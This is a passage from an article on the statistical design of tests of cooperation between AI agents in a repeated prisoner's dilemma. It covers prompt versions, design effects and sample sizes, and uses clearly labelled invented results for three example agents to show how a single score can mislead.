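Running one prompt 1,000 times shows precisely how the model behaves with that prompt, but not how it behaves in this dilemma generally. All 1,000 matches share the same wording, action names and order of options, any of which can change how much a model cooperates. The designer therefore needs many versions of the prompt, with the same rules and payoffs but different wording.

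*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to analyse results that come in related groups, or clusters. Treating related answers as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. On one reading test, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that assumed independence. In the cooperation test, all matches played with one version of the prompt form a cluster.

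Suppose the designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real 20-point difference in average mutual cooperation between two lags, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Suppose also that results vary between matches with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is plausible when many pairs cooperate either almost always or never. If all matches were independent, each lag would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 40² ÷ 20² ≈ 63 matches.

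If each prompt version is used for m matches, the designer has to multiply this number by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a formula that *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between versions. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting intraclass correlations alongside an agent's score. A pilot would have to estimate ρ for this test, but the table assumes it is 0.3.

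| Matches per prompt version | Versions needed | Matches needed at each lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 41 | 82 |
| 5 | 28 | 140 |
| 10 | 24 | 240 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

Adding new versions helps much more than repeating runs. With only five versions, even an unlimited number of matches would provide only as much information as about 17 independent matches, which is not enough.

Using the same versions at both lags is more efficient, because a wording that encourages cooperation at one lag will probably do so at the other. If the effects of wording at the two lags are correlated at 0.5, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives 32 versions, each played twice at each lag, for 64 matches per lag. For each version, the researcher averages the two matches at each lag and takes the difference between the averages, then analyses the 32 differences. According to *GYROval*, the usual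 correction for clusters understates uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 clusters, and analysing the differences avoids this problem.

Testing copies of one agent in all 12 versions of the game would then take 768 matches and about 36,000 requests to the model, most of them in matches with 60 steps. A smaller test may miss important effects because, with this much variation, ten independent matches per setting, the number Nishimoto and colleagues ran, would reliably detect only differences of about 50 points or more.

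A test needs repeated runs even when the model's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) is set to zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. At zero temperature, success rates varied from run to run, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in the setups they describe. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that can change the behaviour under study.

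With 12 versions and several measures, some differences will look significant by chance. The designer should choose a few main comparisons in advance and correct for their number, as *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) did in its prisoner's dilemma tests.

### Three agents and one misleading score

Suppose someone runs a simpler test first. It uses only copies, exact monitoring and a known end, and starts all agents on cooperation. It also runs on a live clock, so if an agent doesn't answer before the step ends, its last action stays in force. The table shows invented averages for three agents.

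| Mutual cooperation rate | Lag 1/60 | Lag 1/8 | Lag 1/2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reciprocator | 92% | 46% | 2% | 47% |
| Slow agent | 100% | 43% | 0% | 48% |
| *Human prediction (median)* | *93%* | *47%* | *0%* | *47%* |

At the shortest lag, all three agents look highly cooperative. Across the three lags, the reciprocator and the slow agent have almost the same average, and both closely follow the human prediction.

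The slow agent appears sensitive to the lag only because it misses deadlines. It chooses to defect every time it answers. On the 60-step grid, it never meets the one-second deadline, so it keeps its starting action, cooperation, for the whole match. On the eight-step grid, it meets the 7.5-second deadline one time in ten. On the two-step grid, it always answers in time, so it always defects.

Reporting the median wouldn't expose this, because the slow agent's median on the eight-step grid is 37.5% and the reciprocator's could easily be the same. The fuller set of measures clearly separates the agents.

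| Measure (invented results) | Unconditional cooperator | Reciprocator | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in time, live clock, lag 1/8 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Mutual cooperation, live clock, lag 1/8, both start on defection | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| Average mutual cooperation at the three lags, clock paused | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| Response to a late defection, live clock, lag 1/60 | None | After one step | None |
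| Partner's earnings from that defection | 12.0 | 8.7 | 12.0 |

The slow agent's missed answers are the first sign of the problem. Starting both copies on defection confirms it, and pausing the clock shows what the agent chooses when it has time. Some tests use a different default, which produces a different error. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the software recorded a defection if it could not read a model's reply after one retry. An agent that meant to cooperate but often gave unreadable replies would look hostile under that rule.

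The live result still matters if the agent will work in real time. In *ROAR* (2026), a test based on action-shooter games, real-time play lowered every model's score most in the cooperative level and changed the models' relative advantages.

The late defection distinguishes the other two agents. A scripted partner that defects for the last 15 seconds earns 12 points from the unconditional cooperator, more than the 10 it would earn by cooperating throughout. The reciprocator defects in return after one second, so the same defection earns the partner only 8.7 points.

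A total cooperation rate can also hide what real models do at the end of a match. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56% of rounds overall but never in the last of ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. This gap is large, but small differences between the newest models mean little because they played each pairing only once.

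Averaging over the 12 versions would hide just as much. These are invented results for the reciprocator playing with copies while the clock is paused.

| Lag | Exact reports, known end | Noisy reports, known end | Exact reports, random end | Noisy reports, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/60 | 92% | 38% | 90% | 36% |
| 1/8 | 46% | 37% | 62% | 49% |
| 1/2 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

When the end is known, noise lowers cooperation by 54 points on the 60-step grid but only 9 on the eight-step grid. This is probably because the agent punishes after a single bad report, and at least one false report is almost certain in 60 steps. The wrongful-punishment rate would show whether this explanation is right. A designer who tested noise only on the eight-step grid would conclude that noise has little effect.

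The verdict on each agent depends on its intended use. The unconditional cooperator works well with copies of itself, but others can exploit it. The reciprocator cooperates well when reactions are fast and reports are accurate, but it would be a poor choice for a slow or noisy setting. The slow agent fails as a cooperator because it defects whenever it has time to answer.

### What a report must state

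- the payoffs, match length and total stakes
- the shortest possible reaction lag, the measured response time, and whether the game waited for answers
- what agents saw of each other's actions, how late and with what error rate
- how matches ended and what agents knew about the ending
- who the partners were, what agents knew about them and what agents remembered from earlier matches
- the starting actions, the default action, and the share of late or invalid answers
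- the results for each version of the game separately, with distributions as well as averages
- the number of prompt versions, the matches per version and the uncertainty after allowing for clusters
- the exact model and prompts or, for trained agents, the timing and discount factor used in training
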